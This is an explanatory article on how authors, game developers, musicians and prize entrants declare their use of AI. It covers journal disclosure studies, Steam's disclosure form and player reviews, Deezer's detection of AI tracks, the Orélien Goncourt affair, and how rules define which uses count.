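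With a disclosure rate of 0.43%, a ratio of 40 to one implies an AI content proportion of about 17%. That figure is closer to a share of text than to a count of papers, because He and Bu estimated it from pooled words and never classified individual papers. The pooled adjectives would look much the same whether AI wrote 17 of every 100 abstracts in full, half of each of 34, or about a sixth of every abstract. If 34% of papers contained AI text, the ratio would be about 80 to one.

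The gap could therefore be wider than He and Bu report if it is counted in papers, but other weaknesses in the study could make it narrower. He and Bu acknowledge that their method may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. The disclosure rate is also uncertain because the sample has only 4,513 full texts from all of 2025. A rate of 0.43% amounts to at most 19 of those papers, and five more declarations would have lowered the ratio to about 32 to one. Some authors will also have declared their AI use only in a cover letter or on a submission form, where He and Bu could not see it.

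The two figures in the ratio also come from different sets of papers. The proportion of AI content comes from the abstracts of millions of papers, and the disclosure rate comes from the smaller number whose full text He and Bu could download. Two thirds of the downloaded papers came from journals where more than three quarters of the papers are open access.

The ratio supports the view that undeclared AI text is common in research papers, but even an exact count of papers containing AI text would not show how many authors had broken a rule. Some journals had no policy, so their authors had no rule to follow. Others exempt polishing, so an author can have a chatbot copy-edit every sentence and properly not declare it, yet the adjectives that chatbots use most will still raise the estimate. He and Bu state that they cannot tell polishing from the generation of new text.

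### What authors say when a form asks them

Authors declare AI use more often when a submission form asks about it. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, made the question compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined the answers from the first seven months. Authors declared AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%), and chatbots were the most common tool. Of those who declared it, 87% had used AI to improve their writing and 28% for something else, such as translation or data analysis.

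The American medical journals of the JAMA Network have asked a similar question since August 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI in Medical Journals* that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) up to May 2025. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report, gives a later figure of 3.3%, out of more than 105,000 manuscripts received by the end of October 2025. The share rose from 1.71% at the start of that period to 5.97% at the end.

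These rates are still far below those in surveys. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their work, and conclude that authors may be under-reporting. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the surveys cover a researcher's work in general, while a disclosure form covers one manuscript. A researcher who used a chatbot for one paper in five could truthfully answer yes on the survey and no on four of the forms. But Perlis, who edits the JAMA Network's AI channel, called AI use "absolutely underreported" and said that journals have to trust authors on this, as they do on other disclosures.

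The BMJ figures also allow a rough check on He and Bu's ratio. If every journal exempted polishing, and 28% of the AI content He and Bu estimated came from other uses, those uses would make up about 5% in early 2025, more than ten times the 0.43% who disclosed AI use. This calculation mixes shares of text with shares of papers, and authors who declare AI use may use it differently from those who don't declare it. Still, it suggests that exemptions for polishing explain only part of the gap.

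### Why fewer statements appear in print

Declared AI use can be much more common on a journal's submission form than in its published articles. Perlis and colleagues report that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open*. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles that the journal published between January 2022 and March 2025, and found mentions of help from a language model in only 15, or 0.2%.

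Timing explains some of this gap, because more than half of the period that Wolfrath and colleagues studied came before the journal began asking about AI. If the journal published at a steady pace and all 15 statements date from after that, about 0.4% of papers published since then include one, which is still only a tenth of the rate declared on the form.

The two teams also counted different things. The JAMA Network's form covers any use of AI to create or edit a manuscript. Wolfrath and colleagues left out AI help with code and figures. They also searched only for the names of particular language models, so they would have missed an author who thanked "an AI writing assistant".

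Editors' decisions may also lower the share of published papers that declare AI use. Across the JAMA Network, manuscripts that editors rejected or that authors withdrew before review were more likely to have declared AI use than manuscripts that editors accepted or sent back for revision. The declarations did not necessarily cause the rejections, because viewpoints and letters declared AI use more often than research articles did, and acceptance rates may differ by article type.

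Authors themselves probably forget to include some statements. Everyone has to answer the question on the form, which takes a second, but the paper includes a statement only if an author remembers to write one or an editor notices a "yes" on the form and asks for one. Nobody seems to have measured how often a declaration on a form fails to reach the published paper, though any journal could check its own records.

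### Declarations compared with a detector

Wolfrath and colleagues also ran all 7,251 articles through Originality.AI, a commercial detector. They counted an article as flagged if the detector rated it more likely than not that AI had generated over a tenth of the text. It flagged 195 articles, and only six of them, about one in 32, disclosed AI help with the writing. This ratio counts papers, unlike He and Bu's, but it comes from a single journal.

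The share of articles flagged each month rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. But the detector also flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before generative AI tools were in wide use. Most of those flags were probably mistakes, so some of the 195 are likely to be mistakes too. The detector did not flag nine of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed AI help, perhaps because the AI had changed too little of the text. Declarations and detector results overlap so little here that neither gives a reliable count of the papers written with AI.

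The detector flagged invited commentaries most often, at 6.7%, compared with 2.2% of research articles. This fits the answers on the JAMA Network's form, where authors were more likely to declare AI use in opinion pieces and letters. JAMA has since replaced disclosure with a ban for some kinds of article. In August 2026 it told authors not to use AI to generate opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026).

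### What the statements contain

Even when authors write a statement, it may tell readers very little. In *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026) read 2,046 research articles published in 24 journals between January and July 2025 and found statements in 51 (2.5%). This is well above He and Bu's rate for early 2025, but the studies differ in field and method, and nearly half of the statements came from one journal, *BMC Medical Education*.

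The statements averaged 43 words. Most named a tool, usually ChatGPT, and said that the authors took responsibility for the result, but described its use in a word or two, such as "editing" or "translation". Ans and colleagues call this "safe" disclosure and suspect that it is "more performative than informative". Forty-two of the 51 articles came from countries where English is not the native language. Some authors also stated that they had *not* used AI. Few of the rules ask for this, but it at least shows that they considered the question.

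Publishers share the blame for the uninformative statements. An author who fills in Elsevier's template with "ChatGPT" and "improve readability" has complied, but a reader cannot tell whether the chatbot corrected ten sentences or rewrote the paper. He and Bu disclose much more in their own declaration. They name the models they used, list three tasks in the analysis, publish their prompts, and separately mention that AI polished part of the text. Few authors are likely to provide this much detail about a grammar check, and few readers would want them to. But when an AI system has classified thousands of journal policies, as theirs did, the detail allows other researchers to repeat the work.

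### Mathematics

Most of the medical authors who declared AI use had used it to improve their prose, but a mathematician may have to declare that an AI found a step in a proof or the whole proof. A mathematician who left that out would be taking credit for the AI's discovery, and colleagues would surely mind that more than an undeclared grammar check.

The formal rules in mathematics are at least as strict as in other fields. Two of the 27 bans that He and Bu found in January 2025 were at the *Journal of Numerical Mathematics* and the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. The *Annals* said it "does not consider papers generated using AI products". It is unclear whether this covers a paper that a mathematician wrote around an argument supplied by AI. According to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's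 position, which requires disclosure and rules out AI authors.

Journals that follow COPE require a human to sign the paper and describe the AI's part in the methods or a similar section. Readers who want to know who found the proof would have to look there, because the byline lists only those who vouch for it.

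## Declaring AI use in a game or a recording

Developers who sell games on Steam declare AI use to potential buyers. In music, the declaration usually goes through a record label or distributor. At least one streaming service, Deezer, also runs its own checks for AI tracks.

### Steam's form

Valve rewrote the AI part of its submission form in January 2026. A developer first says whether they used AI to generate content for the game, its store page or its marketing. According to PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see*, Valve means content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and translations. The developer then says whether the game uses AI to generate content or code during play, for example when a chatbot writes a character's replies.

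Valve says on its AI disclosure form for Steam that many development programs now have AI tools built in, and that "efficiency gains" from them are not its concern. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* interprets this as exempting office work and "presumably" coding helpers. Before the change, a writer for the magazine had wondered whether developers had to declare a marketing spreadsheet made with ChatGPT, or an AI fill tool used on concept art the public would never see. The new wording apparently doesn't require developers to declare either.

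A use of AI is not exempt just because it saves time. A developer must declare a background painted by an image generator, for example, because players see it. Code is harder to classify because it ships with the game but players never look at it. Valve's documentation for the survey has listed code alongside art and sound as content to declare. A developer whose whole program came from an AI tool could find support for declaring it or for leaving it out.

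Some developers declare more than the form seems to require. The Steam page for a remake of *Tomb Raider* carried an AI disclosure, although its makers described the final content as "human-crafted". If that description was accurate, they did not need to disclose anything, according to *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds*.

Valve has extra rules for content generated during play, because its reviewers cannot inspect material that doesn't exist yet. Developers must describe the guardrails that keep the AI from producing illegal content. Valve says it will pull a game from the store if its guardrails fail. Players can report illegal output with a button in the Steam overlay, a menu that opens on top of a running game.

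### What buyers see and what Valve checks

Buyers see the developer's description on the store page, under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure". According to *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (McFerran, 2026), they cannot filter AI games out of their search results, so they have to open each game's page to check. Itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers, has recently added such a filter.

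Before release, Valve checks AI-generated content as it does all other content, to confirm that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing and matches its marketing. Reviewers also compare the survey answers with the game, so they might query a character with six fingers in a game with no AI disclosure. But Valve does not describe any test for undeclared AI use. Developers cannot edit their answers after approval without contacting Steam Support, so if they add AI art in a later update and forget to contact Support, the old statement stays on the page.

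*Valve just changed its Steam release rules* (Dent, 2026) reports that Valve changed the rules in November 2026 to clear a backlog of approvals, and attributes the backlog to a flood of new games, many of them made with AI. Valve has no plans to keep AI-made games out. Tom Giardino, from its Steam business team, told developers in October that he did not want to be "a gatekeeper" deciding which tools they use, according to *Valve won't ban AI-made games* (Output Lag, 2026).

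### How many games disclose AI use

About a fifth of the games released on Steam in the first half of 2025 disclosed AI use, according to an analysis by the company Totally Human, reported in Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025). The share has since doubled, from 20.1% for all of 2025 to 41.0% for 2026 so far, according to GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, which collects the statements from store pages. McFerran reports a Reddit user's separate count, which puts the share at 40.1% for 2026 so far and 49.9% for October alone, up from 26.4% the previous October.

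In 2026, Video Games Chronicle misstated a figure from the 2025 analysis, writing that nearly 8,000 games released in the first six months of 2025 had disclosed AI use. The original report gave that number for the whole Steam library. GaugeDB finds fewer than 4,000 games with AI disclosures among all the releases of 2025.

The share rose even though Valve had narrowed the rule in January, which is less surprising because developers mostly declare material that players can see or hear. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a running count by Totally Human's parent company, sorts the statements by type of use. Of the released games with a disclosure, 66% used AI for two-dimensional images, 29% for marketing material and 17% each for music and translation. Only 2% use AI to generate content during play. Code appears in 14% of the statements, and in 17% of those for unreleased games. Many developers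 therefore either wrote their statement before the rule changed or prefer to mention code anyway.

All these counts leave out developers who used AI without disclosing it. Part of the increase could come from developers becoming more willing to disclose, or more aware that they have to.

### Tim Sweeney's objection

The best-known opponent of the label is Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a competing store. In a 2025 statement quoted in *On Steam AI disclosures* (2025), he accepted AI labels at art exhibitions, where authorship matters, and in marketplaces for licensing digital content, where buyers need to know about rights. He said the labels made no sense in game stores because "AI will be involved in nearly all future production". According to Stuff's *Are video game developers using AI* (2026), he joked that stores might as well make developers disclose which shampoo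 they use.

By June 2026 Sweeney was calling the label a "Scarlet Letter" that makes it "much, much, much harder" for a developer to succeed, in an interview covered by Koselke (2026) in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*.

The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because the label would not cost anyone sales if buyers cared as little about AI as about shampoo. Sweeney could answer that the word "AI" scares off people who would have enjoyed the game, but some players object to AI for reasons unrelated to enjoyment. One reviewer quoted in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) loved a game but felt unable to recommend it because some of its set dressing was AI artwork. Others object that developers who use AI avoid paying artists. Without a declaration, these players often cannot act on their views.

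Sweeney has a better point about how common AI is becoming. If nearly every game carried a label, buyers would learn very little from it and would have to rely on the description underneath.

Many people who make games support disclosure. The composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell have said that players should be told, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). In a survey by the trade site GamesIndustry.biz, 88.4% of games workers wanted Valve to make developers declare any use of generative AI, PC Gamer reports. Almost half disagreed with the narrower rule that Valve introduced in January.

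### How vague the statements are

Yihan Zhang (2025) analysed 584 disclosure texts from Steam games released in 2024, using software to group them by topic and then reading a selection closely. According to Bazzaz and Cooper's summary, developers most often disclosed using AI for voices, visual assets, translation and help with their workflow. Valve sets no standard for how much detail to give, and the disclosures ranged from a single vague phrase to long explanations of the developers' choices.

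Only a minority of disclosures seem completely uninformative. We Love It found that developers named no specific use in 6.3% of released games with a disclosure. But a developer who names a use may still not say how extensive it is. For example, "some images" could mean one poster or every character in the game.

Players notice when a disclosure seems to understate the AI use they see in a game. Bazzaz and Cooper found reviewers comparing disclosures with the game itself, and in one case with archived copies of the store page. One developer had declared using AI for pictures that served as "creative references and sources of inspiration". A reviewer who found hands with too many or too few fingers in the game did not believe this. A vague or minimal disclosure can therefore make players trust a developer less.

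### Whether players rate disclosed games lower

Bazzaz and Cooper also compared players' ratings of two groups of games released between 2010 and 2025, using 508,192 English-language reviews. One group was 5,970 games that disclosed AI use. The other was 5,186 games that players had tagged for procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from rules the developers wrote. Players recommended the game in 68.4% of reviews of games that disclosed AI use and 86.3% of reviews of games tagged for procedural generation.

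Much of this gap of almost 18 percentage points may not be due to the label, because the two groups contain different kinds of games. Games that disclose AI are more often free, and the paid ones are cheaper. The gap was 8 points among paid games and 33 among free ones. Bazzaz and Cooper adjusted for whether a game was free, whether it was unfinished, and how long the reviewer had played, and games that disclosed AI still did worse. They did not adjust for budget or the developer's experience. Beginners with little money may be more likely both to use AI and to make a weak game, which would get poor reviews with or without a label.

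Their figures give another reason for doubt. Only 4.7% of the reviews of games that disclose AI use mention AI. Just 49.5% of those reviews recommend the game, but leaving them out would raise the overall recommendation rate only from 68.4% to about 69.3%. Nearly all of the gap comes from reviews that never mention AI. Some of those players may have disliked the AI art without identifying it, but others were probably bored or annoyed by bugs.

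Other comparisons of ratings disagree. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, found that games disclosing AI use in their sample had typical ratings, with a median of 85.9% positive reviews. Both co-founded companies, at least one of which sells AI tools for game production. Their median gives every game equal weight, while the 68.4% gives every review equal weight, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. However, Bazzaz and Cooper did find a gap when they averaged by game. A study of 2025 releases, described in Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*, found that games disclosing AI use had fewer reviews and lower ratings, but did not establish why.

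Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, counted AI-related keywords in 5,665 negative reviews of 70 games with the AI disclosure label and 936 negative reviews of 19 games without it. They chose games from similar categories and excluded the most popular. The keyword rate was 22.26% for labelled games and 17.20% for the others. When they allowed for the small number of games, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about −3 to +13 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The keywords included "lazy", "soulless" and "stolen", which players also use about games made without AI.

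None of these studies shows that the label caused the reaction, because none compares the same game with and without the label. A player who leaves a bad review may have read the disclosure, noticed the AI art while playing, or disliked the game for some other reason. Researchers could compare reviews from before and after a developer added a disclosure to a released game. They would have to exclude games whose developers disclosed only because players had caught them, since the accusation itself would affect the reviews. Controlled experiments, in which people judge identical work under different labels, avoid this problem, but participants are not usually spending their own money.

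### Music

Most musicians send their songs to a label or distributor, which passes them to streaming services with the credits. In September 2025 Spotify announced that it would show AI credits supplied by labels and distributors, using a format from DDEX, the organisation that sets data standards for the music industry. The credits can show whether AI was used for vocals, instruments or post-production. Spotify said it would not rank songs lower for disclosing AI use. The credits depend on the musician telling the distributor and the distributor passing the information on, so a missing credit does not show that a song was made without AI.

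Deezer uses its own detection software to find fully AI-generated tracks, without waiting for anyone to declare them. It labels these tracks for listeners and leaves them out of its recommendations. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer said it was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had faked them, typically with bots, to collect royalties.

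The fraud figure is a strong argument for detection, since fraudsters are unlikely to declare their songs honestly. But Deezer's label covers only fully AI-generated tracks, so it leaves out a song in which a person sings over an AI backing track. A Spotify credit could disclose the AI backing if the musician declared it.

Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to listeners, banned music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI (*Keeping Bandcamp Human*, January 2026) and asked users to report tracks that seemed to break the rule. Disclosure does not exempt a song from the ban, so musicians who used AI for a substantial part of one have a reason not to disclose it. Bandcamp also reserved the right to remove music on suspicion alone, so a musician who used no AI could lose a release because it sounded AI-generated.

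## Declaring AI use in an entry for a prize

An entrant who doesn't declare using AI can take a prize from someone who followed the rules, whereas a developer who does the same on Steam may disappoint buyers. Organisers can withdraw the award later, but the runner-up will still have missed the publicity that went to the winner.

Many photography and short-story competitions also hide entrants' names, so judges can't ask how someone made a work or compare it with the entrant's earlier work. In 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image and then refused the prize, saying he had wanted to find out whether competitions were ready for such entries. The organisers said he had told them before the announcement that AI was involved. Disclosure achieves little if the rules don't say what organisers should do with the information.

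### Bans, disclosure duties and judges' discretion

Competitions often revise their rules between rounds. Those below date from 2023 to 2025, so an entrant should still read the current edition.

The Nebula Awards, which American science fiction and fantasy writers give to published work, moved from requiring disclosure of AI use to banning it in December 2025. SFWA, the writers' association that runs the awards, had first announced that works written entirely by a language model were ineligible, but that a nominee who had used one in part could stay on the ballot by disclosing this to members, who could then vote as they liked. Many writers objected, and within days SFWA apologised and excluded partly AI-written work too. Nominees still had to disclose any use of a language model during the writing process, but disclosing it now disqualified them.

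Like Bandcamp's ban on AI music, the change gave people a reason to hide their AI use. It also made the definition of AI use matter more. Word processors and search engines now include language models, so a strict interpretation could disqualify a novelist even for reading an automatic summary during research, which the first version would only have required them to disclose.

World Press Photo, a photojournalism prize, also reversed a permissive rule. It had planned to accept AI-generated images in the open-format category of its 2024 contest, which allows more experimental work, but excluded them in November 2023 after photographers protested. A ban is easier to enforce here than in a literary prize because the organisers can ask for the original camera files of photographs that reach the later rounds, while novelists may have drafts but have no equivalent of a camera file.

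The Grammys exclude AI more selectively. Under rules the Recording Academy introduced in 2023, only human creators can win, and the human contribution must be meaningful and relevant to the category. A song written by a person and sung by an AI voice could compete for a songwriting award but not for a performance award. This suits a prize that honours separate crafts, though the organisers still need to know whether a person or AI did each part.

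Starting with the 2024 awards, the Pulitzer Prizes required journalism entrants to disclose whether they had used AI in reporting or telling their stories. Five of that year's 45 finalists said they had, and two of them won. One of the winners, a New York Times team, had trained a system to find bomb craters in satellite images of Gaza. A ban on AI would have excluded this work, even though AI didn't write the story. Disclosure also gives the jury something specific to examine, such as how the reporters checked what the system found.

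For the March 2026 Academy Awards, the film academy did not require filmmakers to disclose AI use. It stated in its rules that AI tools neither helped nor harmed a film's chances, and told voters to consider how far "a human was at the heart of the creative authorship". That instruction is hard to follow because voters can consider only the AI use they happen to know about. A year earlier, voters learned from an interview with the editor of *The Brutalist* that the film had used AI to adjust its actors' Hungarian pronunciation.

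### The accusations against Thélyson Orélien

In the autumn of 2026, a prize jury and two publishers were involved in a dispute over *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), a novel about exile by Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born writer from Quebec. The novel had already won a prize from the French retailer FNAC, according to Kalache (2026) in *Monde du livre*. The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, had then put it on a first list of 16 novels.

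On 21 September an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "Rat on your Claude", after Anthropic's chatbot) accused Orélien of using AI for almost the whole book. An analysis by the detector Pangram supported the accusation, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). Pangram's developer had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the statistical method leaves some uncertainty.

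The novel's publisher in Quebec, Les Éditions du Boréal, suspended promotion of the book. On 25 September, four days after the first accusation, the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its list, as Boursorama reported in *Thélyson Orélien sorti de la sélection du Goncourt* (2026). The Academy said the book was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of AI, and said it wanted to protect the integrity of the prize and promote literature written by women and men.

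The Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, later defended the decision in a radio interview, saying that everything had pointed the same way, whichever detector was used (RTL, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*, 2026). Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because tools that look for similar patterns can make the same mistake about the same writer.

Claudel also cited plagiarism. Journalists had found copied passages in Orélien's earlier writing. The Academy therefore had a second reason to remove the book, unrelated to AI, and it is unclear whether the detector results alone would have led it to do so.

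### The denial and the missing evidence

Orélien answered in detail on 13 October, in a statement that Nolin (2026) reproduced in *Thélyson Orélien répond enfin à la controverse entourant son roman*. He wrote that he had started the novel in 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019. He said he had occasionally used unspecified "tools" for research, particularly on foreign idioms, but that no sentence in the book was written by a machine. He apologised without reservation for the earlier plagiarism, which he blamed on youth and inexperience, and described weeks of threats and racist harassment.

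ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so a file from 2019 containing the passages that the detectors flagged would have been strong evidence in Orélien's favour. Boréal had announced in September that it was helping him collect evidence of how he wrote the book. According to *Allégations d'IA* (Glorieux, 2026), he had given up by 17 October. Boréal said it respected his decision but would have preferred to give definitive answers.

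An author may have innocent reasons for failing to produce old drafts, such as a lost laptop or a habit of overwriting files. Abandoning the search for them is therefore not proof of AI use, but it left Orélien with only his word as evidence, and the plagiarism had already damaged his credibility. In 98.5 Montréal's *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026), the journalist Hugo Meunier also pointed out that Orélien said he delivered the manuscript in 2019, while Boréal said it arrived in 2025.

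By the end of September, the book had sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, and sales had peaked after the accusations, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026). In mid-October, Boréal said sales had slowed since the controversy began, but declined to give figures. It still planned to reprint the novel the following week.

### The files, and what the publishers decided

Boréal cancelled the reprint on 21 October and said it would publish no more books by Orélien. Ndongo reports in *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien* that the publisher had gathered all the working versions of the novel and commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some files. Boréal concluded that Orélien had used AI in the writing process, although he had assured it several times that he had not. It called the situation extraordinary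 and said it would not accept the role of investigating its authors.

The tags are better evidence than a detector score because they come from the working files rather than a judgement about style. But they don't show how much of the book AI wrote. Boréal said it still did not know how much AI was used, as The Straits Times reported in *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026). The finding contradicts an author who denied using AI at all, but it does not confirm the Academy's stronger claim that the book was very largely machine-made.

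Orélien continued to insist that he had written the book himself, according to RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026). His German publisher, Rowohlt, kept its plans for a translation for several more weeks, but announced on 13 November that it would not publish the edition, due in spring 2027, as Knipphals reported in *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen* (2026). Its reason was that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). The novel had been due to appear in translation in more than 20 countries.

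The Academy objected to a book that it thought a machine had largely written, and would presumably have done so even if Orélien had declared the AI use. The two publishers, by contrast, objected because he had not told them. How much AI he had used mattered less to them, since even limited use could make his assurances false.

Kalache sees the affair as an injustice in which literary institutions relied on "inquisitorial" software, sacrificed an author to protect their own authority, and were too quick to suspect a Black writer of fraud. Boréal's findings weaken part of this argument, because the publisher had supported Orélien and examined more than detector results. But the findings do not resolve the complaint about the Academy, which had acted nearly four weeks earlier, before anyone had announced evidence from the drafts.

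The Academy could reply that it had a timetable to keep. Even with access to the author and his working files, Boréal needed a month. If the jury had waited, the novel would have stayed on the list, and the Academy might have honoured a book it believed to be machine-made. Removing it early protected the prize but left Orélien little time to defend himself.

### What organisers can ask for, and when

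Organisers can ask every entrant for a declaration before judging starts, ideally with a list of uses that follows MyBibliotheca's and adds research. Orélien denied using AI to create the novel but admitted using tools for research, and people could easily disagree about whether those answers conflict.

The entry rules should also list what entrants need to keep, such as dated drafts or original camera files, and state that finalists may have to hand them over. If an organiser first mentions this after an accusation, the files may no longer exist.

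Some prizes have no entry form. For example, SFWA's members nominate published works, so SFWA's first chance to question an author is when the author accepts a nomination. A jury that chooses from published books could also question the publisher, who may know only what the author has said.

A competition can require entrants to declare AI use and still judge entries blind. If it bans AI, an administrator can check the declarations without showing them to the judges. If the judges are supposed to weigh AI use, they can see the declarations without the entrants' names.

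It makes sense to ask only finalists for drafts and interviews. Working files often contain the author's name, and few organisers could read the drafts of every entry. It also makes sense to run AI detectors only on finalists' work. Suppose a competition receives 2,000 entries, all made by people, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of human work. Testing every entry would put about 20 innocent entrants under suspicion, while testing 16 finalists would usually flag nobody. Organisers would miss some AI entries that did not reach the final, but those entries would not win anything.

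The checks should take place after the judges have chosen the finalists but before anyone announces them. An entrant who can explain a suspicious result at that stage loses nothing, because the public never hears of it. After the announcement, an entrant may face weeks of accusations before being cleared.

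## Deciding whether a particular use must be declared

Creators willing to disclose AI use still have to work out whether their particular use counts. Under most rules, this depends on one or more of five factors: whether a person or an AI tool produced the words or images, whether the audience encounters the AI output, how much of it there is, which task the tool did, and whether a person reviewed the result.

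### Five ways to draw the line

Whether a use must be declared to Amazon depends on who produced the words or images. Authors usually know whether they or a chatbot wrote the first draft of a chapter, so they don't have to measure anything. But some chapters have no clear first draft. A novelist may write a sentence, let a chatbot continue, rewrite the continuation and ask for alternatives, until nobody can say who produced the paragraph. The test also doesn't cover help with plot and characters, however important.

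Valve's test for Steam is whether players encounter the AI's output. Developers therefore don't have to declare AI use in emails and meeting notes, and disclosure focuses on what buyers are paying for. However, AI can shape a work without leaving any output in it. If an artist closely repaints an AI-generated sketch by hand, players see the AI's design even though the original image isn't in the game. The test would suit research even less, because readers don't see much of the work behind a paper. For example, an AI system could decide which patients to exclude from a study without writing any of the article.

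A minimum threshold exempts trivial uses from disclosure, but the amount of AI-generated text is hard to measure. The Authors Guild's model clause, reprinted by Kill Zone Blog (2026), offers a limit of 5% AI-generated text as one option but does not specify what to count. If a chatbot polishes an 80,000-word novel and changes three words in every 20-word sentence, the author could defend an answer of 15% by counting the 12,000 changed words, 100% by counting altered sentences, or 0% by counting only sentences the chatbot wrote from scratch.

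Many journals and some book publishers decide by task. The University of Chicago Press bans its book authors from using AI for "writing or rewriting text and generating arguments", and a disclosure rule can use the same test. Authors can usually remember what they asked a chatbot to do, and the recipient learns something concrete from a named task. But tasks overlap. A chatbot asked to "make this clearer" might correct the commas, reorder the argument and drop a caveat. According to Bradford, Alex Glynn, the data scientist who wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", also questioned the task categories in He and Bu's study of journals because their examples overlapped so much.

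Some exemptions depend on human review. Under Emory University's *When & How to Disclose AI Use*, staff do not always have to disclose AI use publicly if a person reviewed and approved the final version before publication. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for certain texts. These exemptions make sense if the main worry is errors, because someone has checked for them and can answer for any that remain. They don't help a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote a book, since a publisher could review and approve a machine-written novel in a day. Almost anyone can also claim to have reviewed their own work.

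The right test depends on why the recipient needs the information. A shop that wants to tell readers who wrote a book should ask who or what produced the text. A journal that wants studies to be repeatable should ask which tasks AI was used for. A minimum amount of AI use works best as an addition to one of these tests, so that writers don't have to declare an occasional AI-suggested phrase.

### One novel under three sets of rules

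Suppose a novelist brainstorms a plot with a chatbot, has it rewrite two paragraphs and polish the whole text, and then uses AI to translate the book into German and make the cover. The table shows which of these uses the novelist must declare. The middle column assumes that the novelist delivers both editions to a publisher and follows the Authors Guild's advice.

| Use of AI | To Amazon | To the publisher | To readers under EU law |
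|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming a plot | No | Only if the novelist kept a plot or characters that AI generated | No |
| Rewriting two paragraphs | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Polishing the whole text | No | Yes, if AI rewrote sentences; no for basic spelling and grammar | No |
| Translating the book | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making the cover | Yes | Yes, if the novelist supplies it | Only if it is a deepfake |

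The Amazon column follows from the definitions in Amazon KDP's guidelines, under which rewriting the novelist's own paragraphs probably counts as improving them.

The publisher column needs more interpretation. The Authors Guild's 2026 advice is to disclose any AI-generated text, characters or plot, which includes the two paragraphs. An older edition exempted brainstorming and copyediting. The Guild lets authors decide whether to use AI for a cover, but the publisher needs to know if they did for the copyright registration.

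EU law requires hardly any disclosure for novels because its duty to label AI-generated text applies to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which a novel normally doesn't do. A book about vaccination policy might need a label, unless a person had reviewed it and someone held editorial responsibility for it. The law also covers deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos that people could mistake for authentic ones of real people, places or events. A painted dragon on the cover would not qualify, but a photorealistic picture of a serving president might.

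Buyers of the German edition may never learn that a machine translated it, because Amazon keeps the novelist's answer private and EU law does not require a label.

A researcher would have to declare more. Suppose a researcher has AI suggest a method, rewrite two paragraphs of a paper, polish the text, translate it and draw a diagram. Elsevier would require the researcher to declare the rewriting, the translation, the diagram and any polishing beyond basic checks. Suggesting a method is the use most likely to affect the findings, and Springer Nature permits it if the researcher discloses it. Under Amazon's definitions, the equivalent help with a book would count as brainstorming.

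### Polishing that replaces most of the sentences

A chatbot told to "improve the flow" of a chapter may keep hardly any of the original sentences, even though authors often think of polishing as a small change. Amazon still counts such rewriting as assistance.

The publishers' association STM sets a lower threshold. Its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) distinguishes refining a text from drafting one, and classifies using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text" as drafting. The polished chapter would almost certainly count as drafting. STM does not define "significantly", so a chapter with a third of its sentences replaced could fall into either category.

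The Authors Guild has been strictest about publishers' use of AI in editing. In April 2026 it objected that such editing could inject AI-generated text into the author's work. Its proposed clause had the publisher promise that AI had created none of the publisher's suggested changes to the text. It would be odd to count an AI-written sentence as AI-generated when it came from the publisher's editor but not when it came from the author's own chatbot.

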